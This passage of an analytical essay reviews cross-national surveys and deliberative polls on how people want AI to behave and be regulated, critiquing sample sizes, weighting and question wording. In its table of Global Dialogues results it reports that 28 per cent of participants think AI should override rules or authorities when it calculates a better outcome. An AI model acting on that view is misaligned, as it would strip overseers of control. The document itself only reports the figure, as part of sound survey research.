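For multiple-choice questions, the percentages are simple counts. For open questions, they consist mostly of predictions. Nobody can read 1,000 answers in half an hour, so Remesh shows each participant a random few. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) describes how a model then uses the votes people cast to predict all the votes they did not cast. To compare regions or religions, the software combines the completed table of votes with participants' demographic details, as *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) explains:

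agreement in a group = (members who voted to agree + members predicted to agree) ÷ all members

Suppose that 1,000 people each write an answer and each vote on ten of the others. They cast 10,000 of nearly a million possible votes, and the model predicts the rest, about 99 per cent. Each answer receives about ten real votes. A group of 50 people casts an average of half a vote per answer, yet the software still reports a percentage for that group. The predictions may be accurate, because people who agree about many answers tend to agree about others too, but the model has little data on a small group.

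This matters for some of the project's most striking contrasts. For example, the project reports that in the eighth round, 10 per cent of Buddhist participants and 74 per cent of participants in Western Asia agreed with an answer that a guaranteed income could lead to dullness and violence. If the project used Remesh's usual method, few people in either group voted on that answer.

Remesh also picks out answers that have high support in every group. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) objects that the platform can label such answers "representative" of all participants when they are not. An answer like "AI should help people" would get high support in every group but leave out whatever people disagreed about.

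### How people want AI to behave

The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* summarizes seven survey rounds, with more than 6,000 people, in an index for 2025. Much of it is about how people use AI and whom they trust. The table lists selected results about how AI should behave, plus one result each from the project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* and *Democracy and AI*.

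| View | Share of participants (%) |
|---|---|
| Fear that children will become emotionally dependent on AI | 87.4 |
| Consider AI a valuable educational tool for children | 80.7 |
| Want AI agents to ask permission before acting when the stakes are high | About 80 |
| Support actively discouraging children's attachment to AI | 73.1 |
| Find AI companions acceptable for lonely people | 54 |
| Think AI should override rules or authorities if it calculates a better outcome | 28 |
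| Find AI romantic partners acceptable | 17 |
| Would consider a romantic relationship with an AI | 11 |

Most participants want AI to be a tutor for children, not a friend. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support*, over 70 per cent want schools and parents to discourage emotional bonds with AI. It is less clear what they want the AI itself to do. Someone who holds that view might also want a chatbot to tell a lonely ten-year-old to find human friends, or might think that a machine should not give such advice at all.

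Participants were more relaxed about older people using AI companions than about children using them. Only 12.6 per cent said that the risks of using AI to relieve an older person's loneliness generally outweigh the benefits, and nearly a third said it depends on the individual. To follow both sets of views, a developer would have to find out users' ages. Parents were less strict than other adults about children's use, and more likely to use AI companions themselves (54.5 per cent against 42.2).

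The sixth round covered agents, which are AI systems that act on a user's behalf. Participants considered tasks such as handling money, suggesting medical actions and organising family logistics. About eight in ten preferred a system that asks permission, even if it is slower. Among people who use AI daily at work, 94 per cent wanted a human to step in when the AI makes a mistake.

In the same round, 38 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. People who agree may still want to be asked first, since someone with a low opinion of politicians may not want software to move their savings without permission. *Democracy and AI* gives 58 per cent for a nearly identical statement about local representatives, but that number may come from a different question. Banks reports that 58 per cent of participants trust their chatbots and 30 per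 cent trust their elected representatives, while the index gives 58 per cent as the share who trust chatbots more than representatives. Banks's figures don't establish the index's claim, because some people may trust both equally. For the question about decisions, the 37 or 38 per cent given in several of the project's other reports is the safer figure.

Findings on use and trust are poor evidence of what people think AI should do. For instance, 67 per cent of participants use AI for emotional support at least monthly, but some of them may wish it were less good at keeping them talking. While 55 per cent trust chatbots and only about 34 per cent trust the companies that make them, these figures do not show which of a company's rules participants would change.

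### Sharing the wealth from AI

In the eighth round, the Collective Intelligence Project and its partner Windfall Trust asked 1,041 people in 64 countries how societies should share the wealth that AI creates. The project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports that 52 per cent preferred a future of guaranteed jobs with shorter hours, while 39 per cent preferred a future of guaranteed income in which work is no longer central.

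These questions are about economic policy, not how a model should behave, but the round is useful because it asked for reasons. About 46 per cent said people should share in AI's benefits because AI is built on shared human knowledge, 32 per cent saw sharing as compensation for lost jobs, and 13 per cent saw it as payment for the personal data used in training. People can therefore support the same policy for different reasons, and those reasons affect who should benefit. Compensation for lost jobs would go to people who had lost them, whereas a return on shared knowledge would be owed to everyone.

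The round also shows how much an answer can depend on the question. When asked what their community should get if AI automates many jobs, 57 per cent of participants chose free public services and 10 per cent chose cash. When asked how a global AI fund should deliver its resources, 67 per cent chose cash sent directly to people and 9 per cent chose government grants or better public services. The project suspects that people want public services but do not trust governments to run them, and 56 per cent of participants said they distrust their government. That is plausible, though people may also think a global fund is better at sending money than at running a local clinic.

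### Sixteen people per country

The eighth round averaged about 16 people per country, so one person's answer changes a typical country's result by about six percentage points. The table shows the margin of error for groups of various sizes when about half of a group agrees, and how much two groups of the same size must differ before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. It assumes random samples, so the real uncertainty is greater.

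| People in the group | Margin of error (points) | Gap needed between two such groups (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | ±25 | 35 |
| 100 | ±10 | 14 |
| 250 | ±6 | 9 |
| 1,041 | ±3 | 4 |

If eight out of 16 Kenyans agreed with a statement, support in Kenya could be anywhere from 25 to 75 per cent. Comparisons between countries are therefore mostly worthless, except perhaps for the few largest. Comparisons between continents can detect large differences. The worldwide figures are precise enough to show that far more people want to be asked first than do not, but not precise enough to establish small changes between rounds. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* notes that slightly more people in each round agreed that AI could make better decisions than their representatives. With about 1,000 people per round, a rise of less than four points could easily be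 chance.

Some of the project's regional findings rest on differences too small for its samples to establish. In Europe, 41 per cent gave lost jobs as the reason for sharing AI's wealth and 39 per cent gave shared knowledge, so the project says that the worldwide pattern "flipped" there. Even with 200 Europeans in the sample, that lead would amount to four people. The same pattern was much clearer in the Middle East and North Africa, where 50 per cent mentioned lost jobs. The project also describes North America as an exception on guaranteed jobs, because only 47.2 per cent preferred them, compared with 40.8 per cent who preferred guaranteed income. Those percentages would fit 59 and 51 people out of 125. In a sample of that size, a lead of six points is compatible with the worldwide lead of 13.

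The widest regional gap in *People are relying on AI for emotional support* was on AI's effect on personal relationships, where agreement ranged from 13 per cent in Central Asia to 88 per cent in Central America. Central Asia has about 1 per cent of the world's population, so a round with proportional quotas would include about ten people from there. In a group of eight, one person is 13 per cent and seven are 88 per cent. The gap would be stronger evidence if the two regions had been chosen in advance, but the project was reporting the largest gap it had found across all its questions. It concludes that the variation "proves that top-down, universal AI governance will fail". That claim is far too strong, especially since the same article reports near-universal worry about children's dependence on AI, where a universal rule might work fairly well.

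### A representative sample of the globe

The index describes the participants as "a representative sample of the globe", and the Collective Intelligence Project told a reader who asked about its methods that one round used "a stratified representative sample". Having 16 people per country does not by itself refute the claim, because a sample can represent the world without representing any one country, but who those people are is a more serious problem.

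Evan Hadfield of the Collective Intelligence Project has measured how closely the participants match the world's population. Hadfield (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, gives each survey a score:

score = 1 − ½ × (sum of the gaps between each group's share of the sample and its share of the population)

A score of 1 means a perfect match. The formula halves the sum because each extra person in one group means one too few in another, so every mismatch is counted twice. Over the first seven rounds, the Global Dialogues averaged 0.99 for gender, 0.83 for continent and 0.60 for country. For combinations of country, gender and age, such as Indian women in their forties, the average was 0.34, which is poor on Hadfield's scale. Even a perfectly chosen sample of 1,000 could reach only 0.79, because there are more such combinations than participants. The eighth round scored 0.30, the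 lowest so far, according to the Collective Intelligence Project.

The project's score for urban and rural residence was about 0.63. Because there are only two categories, this means the rural share of the sample was about 37 percentage points too low. Roughly 45 per cent of the world's people live in rural areas, so rural residents probably made up only about 8 per cent of participants.

Researchers can correct for such gaps by giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups, but the results then depend heavily on a few individuals. Hadfield calculates that, after weighting by country, gender and age, an average round is about as precise as a random sample of 189 people. That raises the margin of error on a worldwide figure from three percentage points to about seven. Weighting also cannot correct for groups with no participants or for the absence of villagers who have never been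 online.

The World Values Survey scored even lower than the Global Dialogues on country, gender and age (0.20), because each of its waves covers fewer countries and it interviews similar numbers of people in large and small ones. But it has about 58,000 respondents per wave, which gives an effective sample size of about 5,700 after weighting. Interviewing similar numbers of people in each country suits comparisons between countries, which is also why UNDP's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* interviewed about 1,000 people per country, mostly by telephone.

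The project describes the survey more carefully in *Built on Shared Knowledge* than in its index. It says that the survey is not a nationally representative poll and did not aim for precision at country level. It also says that participants need reliable internet access and are mostly urban and digitally engaged, with 67 per cent under 35. Almost all (98 per cent) encounter AI at least weekly. By contrast, Lau and Nugroho point out in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that awareness and use of AI in the general population differ so much between countries that questions that are easy in one may confuse people in another. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, likewise reports that adoption and trust vary widely across the 37 countries in a Gallup survey.

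The people missing from the Global Dialogues are therefore mostly old, rural, offline or unable to read any of the seven languages. Their absence probably affects some results more than others. Older villagers may well share the worry about children's attachment to AI, but the share who accept AI romantic partners, 17 per cent in this sample, would probably be lower in a sample with more older people.

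### What developers and governments have done with the results

To get its findings used, the project invites organisations to become "committed audiences" that promise to take the public's views into account. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute made such promises for its earlier consultations in 2023 and 2024. In *Democracy and AI*, the project says that Meta, the Canadian AI company Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used insights from the Global Dialogues to test their assumptions and decide what to evaluate. It adds that governments in Asia, Europe and Africa used the findings in advisory reports and procurement planning.

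These are the project's own accounts, and they include no example of a rule or model that changed as a result. By contrast, Collective Constitutional AI produced a trained model, and OpenAI's survey led to new wording in the Model Spec. *Democracy and AI* reports over 10,000 participants in six dialogues during 2025, whereas Hadfield's figures for the first seven rounds add up to about 7,500.

Some of the project's contacts with developers are easier to trace. The project contributed the sixth round's findings on agents to a forum that Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab convened with Meta, Cohere, Oracle and PayPal. OpenAI hosted an event where the project announced the winners of a contest to build something with the project's data, and an OpenAI research scientist was one of the judges. Neither contact shows that a company changed its product, though companies do not always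 disclose what influenced them.

The most concrete use of the survey data is in testing language models. Zarinah Agnew, the project's research director, describes using it to check how well they predict the answers of particular groups. This could expose the stereotyping that researchers found when they asked GPT to estimate moral views in 48 countries. But if a group has only ten members, a model could predict its region's opinion correctly and still fail to match the sample. For open questions, the "human" percentages might be largely a model's predictions, and the test would then partly measure whether two models agree. Multiple-choice answers from groups of a hundred or more would make a fairer test.

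## Deliberative polls on AI in several countries

A deliberative poll gives people time to learn about a question and discuss it before they answer. OpenAI's participants instead judged one conversation at a time, and participants in the Global Dialogues voted on one another's answers without talking. Since 2023, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, directed by the political scientist James Fishkin, has worked with Meta on deliberative polls about AI in nine countries. Participants changed their minds on some questions, but the discussions brought the countries' views only slightly closer together.

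### How a deliberative poll works

The organisers recruit a sample of a country's adults and survey them. Participants then read or watch briefing material with arguments for and against each proposal. They discuss the proposals in small groups, agree on questions for a panel of experts with competing views, and hear the answers. They then answer the original survey questions again. In Stanford's polls on AI, groups of about ten meet by video, and software manages the queue of speakers, prompts quiet people to talk and intervenes if someone is rude.

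Unlike an ordinary survey, which estimates what people think now, a deliberative poll estimates what they would think if everyone had studied and discussed the question. Its results may therefore be a better guide to which rules people would accept on reflection, but they are a poor forecast of how customers will react to a new product.

Opinions can also change because of the news, or because people have seen the questions before. To allow for this, the organisers put the same questions at the same two times to a control group that does not attend the event:

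effect of the event = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

For example, people in four countries rated from 0 to 10 their support for chatbots using past conversations without telling the user. Brazilian participants' average fell from 5.08 to 4.02 while the control group's hardly changed, so the event lowered support by about 1.15 points. German participants' average fell by 0.91, but the German controls' fell by 0.45, so the event accounts for only about half of the drop.

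### Chatbots in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States

Meta's first forum on generative AI brought together 336 people in Brazil, 402 in Germany, 414 in Spain and 393 in the United States over a weekend in October 2023. Another 1,108 people formed the control groups. Participants considered 38 proposals about how chatbots should behave. The table shows the percentage who supported five of them before and after the forum (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*). The last column gives the gap in percentage points between the countries with the highest and lowest support.

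| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without telling the user | 42 → 30 | 34 → 25 | 45 → 38 | 44 → 34 | 11 → 13 |
| Let informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots | 38 → 38 | 26 → 37 | 30 → 37 | 37 → 37 | 12 → 1 |
| Draw on international organisations' views even if local ones conflict | 70 → 62 | 65 → 63 | 47 → 55 | 52 → 55 | 23 → 8 |
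| Use people's online activity to personalise replies | 70 → 65 | 33 → 32 | 57 → 59 | 47 → 43 | 37 → 33 |
| Encourage informed users to share their deepest feelings | 64 → 71 | 56 → 56 | 58 → 66 | 57 → 56 | 8 → 15 |

Participants in the four countries agreed most clearly that chatbots should be honest about what they are. After the discussions, over 90 per cent in each country wanted users to be told at some point that they were talking to a machine. They disagreed about how often, and no option had majority support in any country. In the United States, support for a reminder with every reply fell from 34 to 19 per cent, perhaps because participants had considered how annoying the reminders would be.

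Discussion may also have helped people distinguish two proposals. Before it, 54 per cent of Brazilians wanted chatbots to draw on the views of the user's national organisations regardless of those organisations' human rights records, and 53 per cent wanted this only if the views respected human rights. Afterwards, the figures were 44 and 61 per cent. In all four countries, more people ended up supporting the version with the human rights condition. This is some evidence that the public would accept the compromise between local custom and human rights described earlier, although the change in Brazil was not clearly larger than in its control group.

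Support can rise without opponents changing their minds. German support for allowing romantic relationships rose by 11 points, yet opposition stayed at about 50 per cent. Most of the new supporters probably came from the people who had answered "don't know", whose share fell from 13 to 5 per cent. The German participants had also started out more opposed than the German controls, so part of the convergence on this proposal may reflect an unusual sample becoming more typical.

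### Agents that act for people

Meta and Stanford held a forum on AI agents in October 2024 with, by Meta's count, 887 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. They discussed how agents should personalise what they do and how agents and users should interact, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025). Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* reports that participants in India were initially most excited about using AI to find information and least excited about using it for companionship.

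Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta for the Industry-Wide Forum of November 2025, which had 503 participants from the United States and India. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance, but Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that they were more open to such uses if the agent protected their privacy or needed their approval before finishing. The Collective Intelligence Project's survey also found a preference for agents that ask first.

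Participants in both countries also preferred agents that adapt to the user's culture. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, they wanted the agent to ask about the user's culture instead of guessing it from location or language. A user in Delhi could then tell the agent that she does not share her neighbours' customs. Neither announcement gives percentages, so it is unclear how far opinion moved or how much the two countries differed.

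### AI glasses in the United States and India

Stanford held another forum with Meta in November 2025, on glasses with a built-in AI assistant, and published detailed figures in June 2026. The 319 American participants deliberated in English and the 261 Indian participants in Hindi. The table shows support for some of the proposals, from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's (2026) reports on the United States and on India.

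| Proposal | US (%) | India (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The glasses record only when the user tells them to | 73 → 86 | 81 → 81 | 9 → 4 |
| The glasses decide by themselves when to record | 18 → 16 | 53 → 39 | 34 → 23 |
| Governments decide how people use them in public | 32 → 39 | 65 → 74 | 33 → 35 |
| People decide for themselves how to use them in public | 59 → 68 | 73 → 71 | 14 → 4 |
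| Workplaces and schools decide how people use them there | 63 → 80 | 75 → 80 | 12 → 1 |

Large majorities in both the United States and India wanted users to control recording and wanted workplaces and schools to set their own rules. The two countries were as divided over the government's role in public places after the discussions as before. In the discussions, American participants doubted their government's motives and competence, while Indian participants saw theirs as having the "strongest authority".

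The Indian answers are harder to interpret than the American ones. After deliberation, at least half of Indian participants supported each of four options for who decides how people may use the glasses in public: governments, individuals, companies and the AI assistant itself. Participants may have wanted a combination of law, company policy and personal discretion, or they may have been readier to agree with whatever they were asked.

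### Whether discussion brought countries closer

For the forums on chatbots and on glasses, the table shows the average gap between the countries that rated each proposal highest and lowest. If those countries' average ratings of a proposal are 7 and 5, the gap is 2. The table covers the chatbot proposals for which Chang and colleagues give ratings from both participants and controls before and after the forum, and the proposals about how people should use the glasses today.

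| Group | Proposals | Average gap before | Average gap after | Gap narrowed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot participants, four countries | 25 | 1.06 | 0.97 | 16 |
| Chatbot controls, four countries | 25 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 11 |
| Glasses participants, US and India | 19 | 1.80 | 1.63 | 12 |

Discussion probably brought countries closer, since the gap between the control groups grew slightly while the gap between the participants shrank. But it removed only about a tenth of the original difference. The chatbot participants also ended up further apart than the controls had been at either time.

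Opinion in all four countries moved in the same direction on 10 of the 26 chatbot proposals rated from 0 to 10, compared with about three expected by chance. For example, support for using past conversations without telling the user fell in all four, and Germany remained the most opposed.

When asked more broadly whether AI has a positive effect on their lives, participants became more positive in every country at every forum. In 2023 the gap between Brazil and the United States stayed almost unchanged, at about 27 points. In 2024 the share with a positive view rose from 77 to 89 per cent in Nigeria but only from 63 to 64 per cent in South Africa, so the widest gap between countries grew from 15 to 25 points.

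Discussion also left large disagreements within countries. After the 2023 discussions, the four countries were within about one point of each other on allowing romantic relationships with chatbots. But Americans under 45 had been about 20 to 40 points more supportive of this and related proposals than older Americans before the discussions, and these age gaps were among the most persistent afterwards. In Germany, about 60 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women thought chatbots should be able to say offensive things in certain settings, and discussion hardly narrowed that gap. However, the views of people with and without experience of using chatbots generally moved closer together.

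### Who takes part and who sets the agenda

Chang and colleagues stress that the 2023 event was "four independent deliberations". Each used its own language, and participants never had to persuade anyone from another country. If Germans and Brazilians moved closer together, it was probably because they had read the same briefing material and considered the same trade-offs, not because they had heard each other's objections. Separate meetings make it easier for people who speak only one language to take part, but researchers cannot use them to test whether a German's argument for privacy would convince a Brazilian.

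The sponsors also influence what people discuss. Meta chose the four countries for the 2023 forum, all of which have many Meta users. Meta says it looks for topics that are important to society, involve difficult trade-offs and affect more than one product. Its influence is easiest to see in the proposals' assumptions. Participants in the glasses forum considered three ways for the glasses to record, all of which assume that people will wear them. A participant who thought nobody should wear a camera in a café could only choose the least objectionable option.

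The organisers answer concerns about bias by pointing to outside review. An advisory committee vets the briefing material, and participants question experts with competing views. For the Industry-Wide Forum, the reviewers included the Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for Democracy and Technology and Indian academics. These checks should catch one-sided arguments, but they help less with questions the sponsors leave out.

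Positive views of AI increased at every forum, and a critic might also suspect that holding the events with an AI company caused this. But Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues found something similar in an earlier deliberative poll on AI in government. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, participants who learned about the use of AI in resettling refugees, welfare-to-work programmes and parole became more supportive of it overall, and the study had a control group. Fishkin and his Stanford colleague Alice Siu co-wrote that study, so it is not fully independent evidence.

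Recruitment is another weakness. For the chatbot forum, the polling company YouGov interviewed about 16,300 people from its online panels, and 9.4 per cent of them took part. Weighting can correct for differences in age and education, but not for an unusual willingness to spend a weekend discussing chatbots. About 60 per cent of participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar product, probably a higher share than in the general population in 2023. In the Indian sample for the glasses forum, 62 per cent were men and only 18 per cent lived in rural areas, where most Indians live. Stanford nevertheless calls both samples representative of their countries.

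Stanford hopes that informed opinion will give companies "durable steers", but the published comparisons end shortly after the events. Participants may return to their old views once they are back with their usual news and friends. Surveying participants and controls again a year later would show whether this happens. Chang and colleagues point out that unchanged opinions are also informative, because people kept them after hearing the arguments against them. Those opinions may well last longer than the new ones.

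Companies do not have to follow the results. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) says the company publishes them so that other companies, governments and researchers can also benefit. As an example of how it has used a forum, Meta cites a tool for automatically muting speech in its virtual worlds, but that tool came from an earlier forum on harassment there, not from the AI forums.

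### What happened to the reasons

The 2023 report is almost entirely about changes in ratings. Chang and colleagues summarise a few themes from the discussions, such as privacy and transparency, but leave the analysis of participants' arguments to later reports. The discussions should contain many of the reasons on which an overlapping consensus depends.

The 2026 reports on AI glasses use transcripts and quote participants, but they do not count how many people gave each reason. Several quotations are identical in the American and Indian reports, including one participant's worry that constant recording would "disrespect" people who don't want to be recorded. The groups met separately and in different languages, so readers cannot tell which country these quotations came from.

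This makes even the closest agreement between the two countries hard to interpret. About 80 per cent of participants in each wanted workplaces and schools to set the rules for AI glasses, and both reports mention cheating by students and the security of data at work. But Americans might mainly want to keep the government out, while Indians might trust a headteacher to know what pupils need. Researchers could test this by coding each country's transcripts separately, much as Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale coded the instructions in PRISM.

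## Cross-national surveys on regulating AI

In Stanford's forum on AI glasses, Americans and Indians agreed that users should control recording but remained divided over the government's role. People can agree on how an AI system should behave but disagree about who should have the power to enforce it. For example, two people may both want a chatbot to refuse to help a stalker, while one wants a regulator to fine companies whose chatbots do help and the other would rather leave it to the companies. Similarly, surveys on regulation find that people in most countries want regulation and put safety ahead of innovation, but that countries differ more on who should make the rules.

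### A choice between safety and innovation

The best evidence comes from a conjoint experiment described by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. The experiment, run in December 2025, had 14,239 participants from online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants first rated how far they agreed that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7. National averages ranged from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China, all above the midpoint of 4.

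Each respondent then compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. The proposals varied in three ways:

- The purpose was to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI".
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules.
- The rules would apply at either the national or the international level.

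For policing, for example, a respondent might have had to choose between national safety rules from technology firms and international innovation rules from governments.

Respondents were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation. They favoured government over firms, and international over national rules, by only about three points each. In three-sevenths of the pairs, however, both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose could not affect the choice. Dividing the unrounded gap of 12.5 points by the remaining four-sevenths gives about 22 points, so respondents chose safety over innovation by 61 per cent to 39 when a pair offered both.

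The table converts the national results in the same way. Figures above 50 favour the option named first, and an asterisk marks figures whose difference from 50 could be due to chance.

| Country | Safety over innovation (%) | Government over firms (%) | International over national (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 58 | 48 | 54 |
| China | 51* | 59 | 46 |
| Germany | 68 | 55 | 54 |
| India | 53* | 51* | 55 |
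| South Africa | 62 | 47* | 56 |
| United Kingdom | 69 | 55 | 53 |
| United States | 65 | 52 | 50* |

The preference for safety in China was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). If Chinese people had no preference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 7 per cent of the time, and researchers usually require less than 5 per cent. The estimate is fairly precise, though, so the true figure is unlikely to be much above 52 per cent. The preference in India also fell just short of significance, but that estimate is less precise because few Indians with little education took part, and the researchers' correction for this counts some of them as 17 people each.

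Respondents also rated each proposal from 1 to 7. Even proposals aimed at innovation averaged above the midpoint, and a safety aim raised the average rating by only 0.2 points, so people who chose safety were not necessarily against innovation.

### Who should make the rules

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that citizens broadly prefer safety, government authority and international rules. The pooled results support this, but only respondents in Germany and the United Kingdom clearly favoured all three. Brazilians leaned slightly towards self-regulation by technology firms, while Indians and South Africans had no clear preference between firms and government. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans were evenly split between national and international rules.

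Much of the pooled preference for government comes from China. Across all seven countries, respondents preferred government proposals to those from firms about 52.5 per cent of the time on average. Without China, the average would be 51.4 per cent.

The pooled results give the seven countries about equal weight. Weighting them by population would give China and India nearly four-fifths of the total. The preference for safety, the experiment's most striking result, would then fall from 61 per cent to about 54, level with the preference for government.

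People in a country can still accept a combination without favouring every part of it. The national results can be used to estimate how often people would choose each of the eight possible combinations over the other proposals. International safety rules made by governments are the only combination that people would choose more than half the time in all seven countries, ranging from 54 per cent in China to 65 per cent in Germany and the United Kingdom. This combination would also win under the max-min rule, which selects the option whose lowest national figure is highest. But Chinese respondents would choose a national version more often, and Brazilians would more often choose a version made by firms.

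Opinions about who should make the rules also depended on how AI was being used. Overall, respondents had no clear preference between government and firms for the workplace, but favoured government for policing and warfare. Respondents in Brazil and South Africa leaned towards firms only for the workplace. In most countries, support for international rules was strongest for warfare, but Chinese respondents strongly preferred national rules in that area. This disagreement matters because an international agreement on autonomous weapons would achieve little without China.

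The preference for government may also be less settled than the preference for safety. The researchers showed the three topics in random order, and the gap in favour of government was three to four points larger in the second and third topics than in the first. This implies that people had almost no preference for government in their first few choices. They may have come to favour government control as they read about more uses of AI, or they may have settled on a simple rule to get through the survey. The preference for safety hardly changed with the order.

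Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, are less keen on international rules because their countries have more to lose from them. They also suggest that people look to private firms in countries where the state is less able to govern complex technology. Both explanations are plausible, but seven countries are too few to test them.

Differences between social groups were about as large as some differences between countries. The researchers compared people who had a high income, a high level of education and a professional or managerial job with people who had none of these. The first group's preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker and its preference for government 8.6 points stronger. Politicians and officials mostly belong to this group, so they may overestimate how much the public wants innovation and wants them in charge.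 Left-right ideology made little difference.

### Optimism and trust

Other surveys show how much expectations of AI vary between countries. Nearshore Americas reports that in UNDP's survey of 21 countries, which ended in January 2025, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents were confident that AI serves society's best interests, as were more than 60 per cent of those in India, Nigeria, Egypt, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. People in the richest countries may trust AI less, according to Tech Brew's *UN report finds gaps in global AI use and attitudes* (2025).

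The polling company Ipsos has found a similar divide in its annual survey of about 30 countries. In 2025, an average of 59 per cent thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The newest wave, Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), again found people in Asia and Latin America more positive on average. Almost as many people were excited about AI as were nervous, and many were both.

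Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* covered 25 countries in the first half of 2025 and let respondents say they were equally concerned and excited about AI. The share who were more concerned than excited ranged from about half in countries such as the United States, Italy and Brazil to 16 per cent in South Korea. No more than three in ten people in any country were mainly excited.

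These gaps in optimism may not reflect different values, because optimism is partly a prediction. Two people who care equally about safety can disagree about how dangerous AI will be. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people who saw AI as a greater risk preferred safety more strongly, and Chinese respondents were the most inclined to see AI as an opportunity. Their weak preference for safety may therefore come from expecting less harm. Comparing Chinese and British respondents who see the same level of risk would show how much of the difference between 51 and 69 per cent remains.

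Trust in regulators varies more than optimism does. Pew Research Center found that 89 per cent of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 22 per cent of Greeks. The median across countries was 55 per cent. A median of 53 per cent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China.

People's trust in a foreign power to regulate AI largely follows their opinion of that power. In Turkey, for example, Pew Research Center found that 57 per cent of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, against 12 per cent of those with an unfavourable view. The rankings of which powers people trust to regulate AI may have changed since 2025. Schulman, Silver and colleagues (2026) report in *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.*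 that more people in their survey of three dozen countries had confidence in Xi than in Trump.

Trusting the government to regulate AI is different from preferring it to technology firms. Indians had the highest trust in government in Pew's survey but showed no clear preference for government over firms in the experiment, possibly because they trust companies too. Lundgren and Tallberg found that trust in technology companies was generally higher than trust in government, especially in India and South Africa. The samples also differ. Pew interviewed Indians face to face, while the experiment recruited them online, and 58 per cent of its Indian participants had a high level of education.

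Americans leaned slightly towards government in the experiment despite trusting it little. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a Pew survey in which 67 per cent distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59 per cent distrusted companies. Someone who thinks officials are incompetent may still object to companies writing their own rules. Low trust doesn't show that people want less government control, because a question about trust doesn't require them to choose between the government and an alternative.

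The wording of trust questions also matters. In nearly the same two weeks of spring 2025, Pew found that 44 per cent of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, while Ipsos found that 31 per cent trusted their government to do so responsibly. Differences between the samples may explain some of the 13-point gap, but people can also think more highly of their country than of its current government.

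### What people choose when they choose safety

PRISM's participants used the same words, such as "unbiased", for different requests. The conjoint experiment's respondents in seven countries could likewise mean different things by "safety", but its design makes this less likely in two ways. First, respondents often had to reject a proposal for innovation to choose one for safety, whereas in an ordinary survey they could have approved of both. Second, the proposals specified safety "against AI harms", and a short introduction to each topic gave examples of those harms alongside AI's benefits.

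For the workplace, the introduction mentioned lost jobs. For policing, it mentioned bias, excessive policing and invasions of privacy. For warfare, it mentioned arms races, human responsibility and the laws of war. These details matter most for policing, because if the proposals had just said "safety", someone who wanted more facial recognition to catch burglars could have chosen the same answer as someone who wanted less of it to protect innocent people.

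The options were still aims rather than rules. A respondent who chose safety in the workplace might have wanted a ban on replacing call-centre staff with AI, a tax on companies that do it, or free retraining for workers who lose their jobs. Germans and South Africans could agree on the aim but disagree on all three measures.

Safety's lead was also nearly the same for each subject, at about 12 points for the workplace, 12 for policing and 14 for warfare, even though losing a job to software is a very different harm from being hit by an autonomous missile. People may have a general principle that protection from harm comes before technical progress, or they may have responded to the word "safety" similarly whatever it referred to.

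An Ipsos (2026) poll for Google shows how much the alternative to regulation affects people's answers. In September and October 2025, Ipsos surveyed about 21,000 people online in 21 countries, including all of the experiment's countries except China. According to Stanford HAI, 58 per cent put "advancing science, medicine, and other fields" first, and 41 per cent chose protecting industries through regulation. From this poll alone, a reader might conclude that people worldwide prefer innovation.

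The two results are compatible, because the poll asked about protecting industries, while the experiment asked about protecting people. The poll also described progress as "medicine", which is more attractive than the experiment's "technological innovation in AI". A person could reasonably put cancer research ahead of protecting taxi companies and still put protection from biased policing ahead of better surveillance software.

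Researchers could test whether people share a principle by asking about specific rules and their drawbacks instead of "safety". For example, they could ask whether police should need a judge's approval to use facial recognition, even if some crimes then go unsolved. They could also vary whether the government, a company or an international body would enforce the rule. If Brazilians and Germans accepted the same rule but preferred different enforcers, that would be much clearer evidence that they agree on aims but disagree about who should have authority.

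## Whether answers from different countries can be compared

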